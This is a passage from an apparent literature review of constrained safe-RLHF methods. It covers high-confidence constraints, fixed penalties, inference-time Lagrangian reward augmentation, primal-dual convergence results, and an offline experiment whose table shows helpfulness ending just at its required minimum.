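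Several later methods address the weakness of a limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a constraint that must hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold, so it also doesn't reward reducing harm below that threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward and cost while the model generates its response, without changing the model's weights.

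Other papers study convergence. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimistic updates to language models. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) prove convergence for two methods that need no reward or cost model. People compare responses and judge whether they are harmful, and the methods use the harm judgments to update the multiplier.

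*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) does report a final value next to its limit, with the roles of the two goals reversed. It maximizes a safety score while keeping a helpfulness score at or above −0.6473. The experiment used recorded data with two candidate responses per prompt:

| Score | Before training | After, on 74,000 training examples | After, on 7,000 test examples |
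|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (minimum −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |

On the training data, helpfulness ended within 0.0006 of the required minimum, as complementary slackness predicts for a binding constraint. On the test data, it was slightly above the minimum. Both scores come from learned models, so the close match shows that the optimization worked, but not that people would judge the responses to be just helpful enough.

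Reversing the roles also means that training concentrates on making the model safer once it is helpful enough, whereas Safe RLHF concentrates on making it more helpful once it meets the cost limit. For harms that still matter below any limit, this is an alternative to a permanent penalty on cost, but the designer has to decide how much helpfulness is enough.
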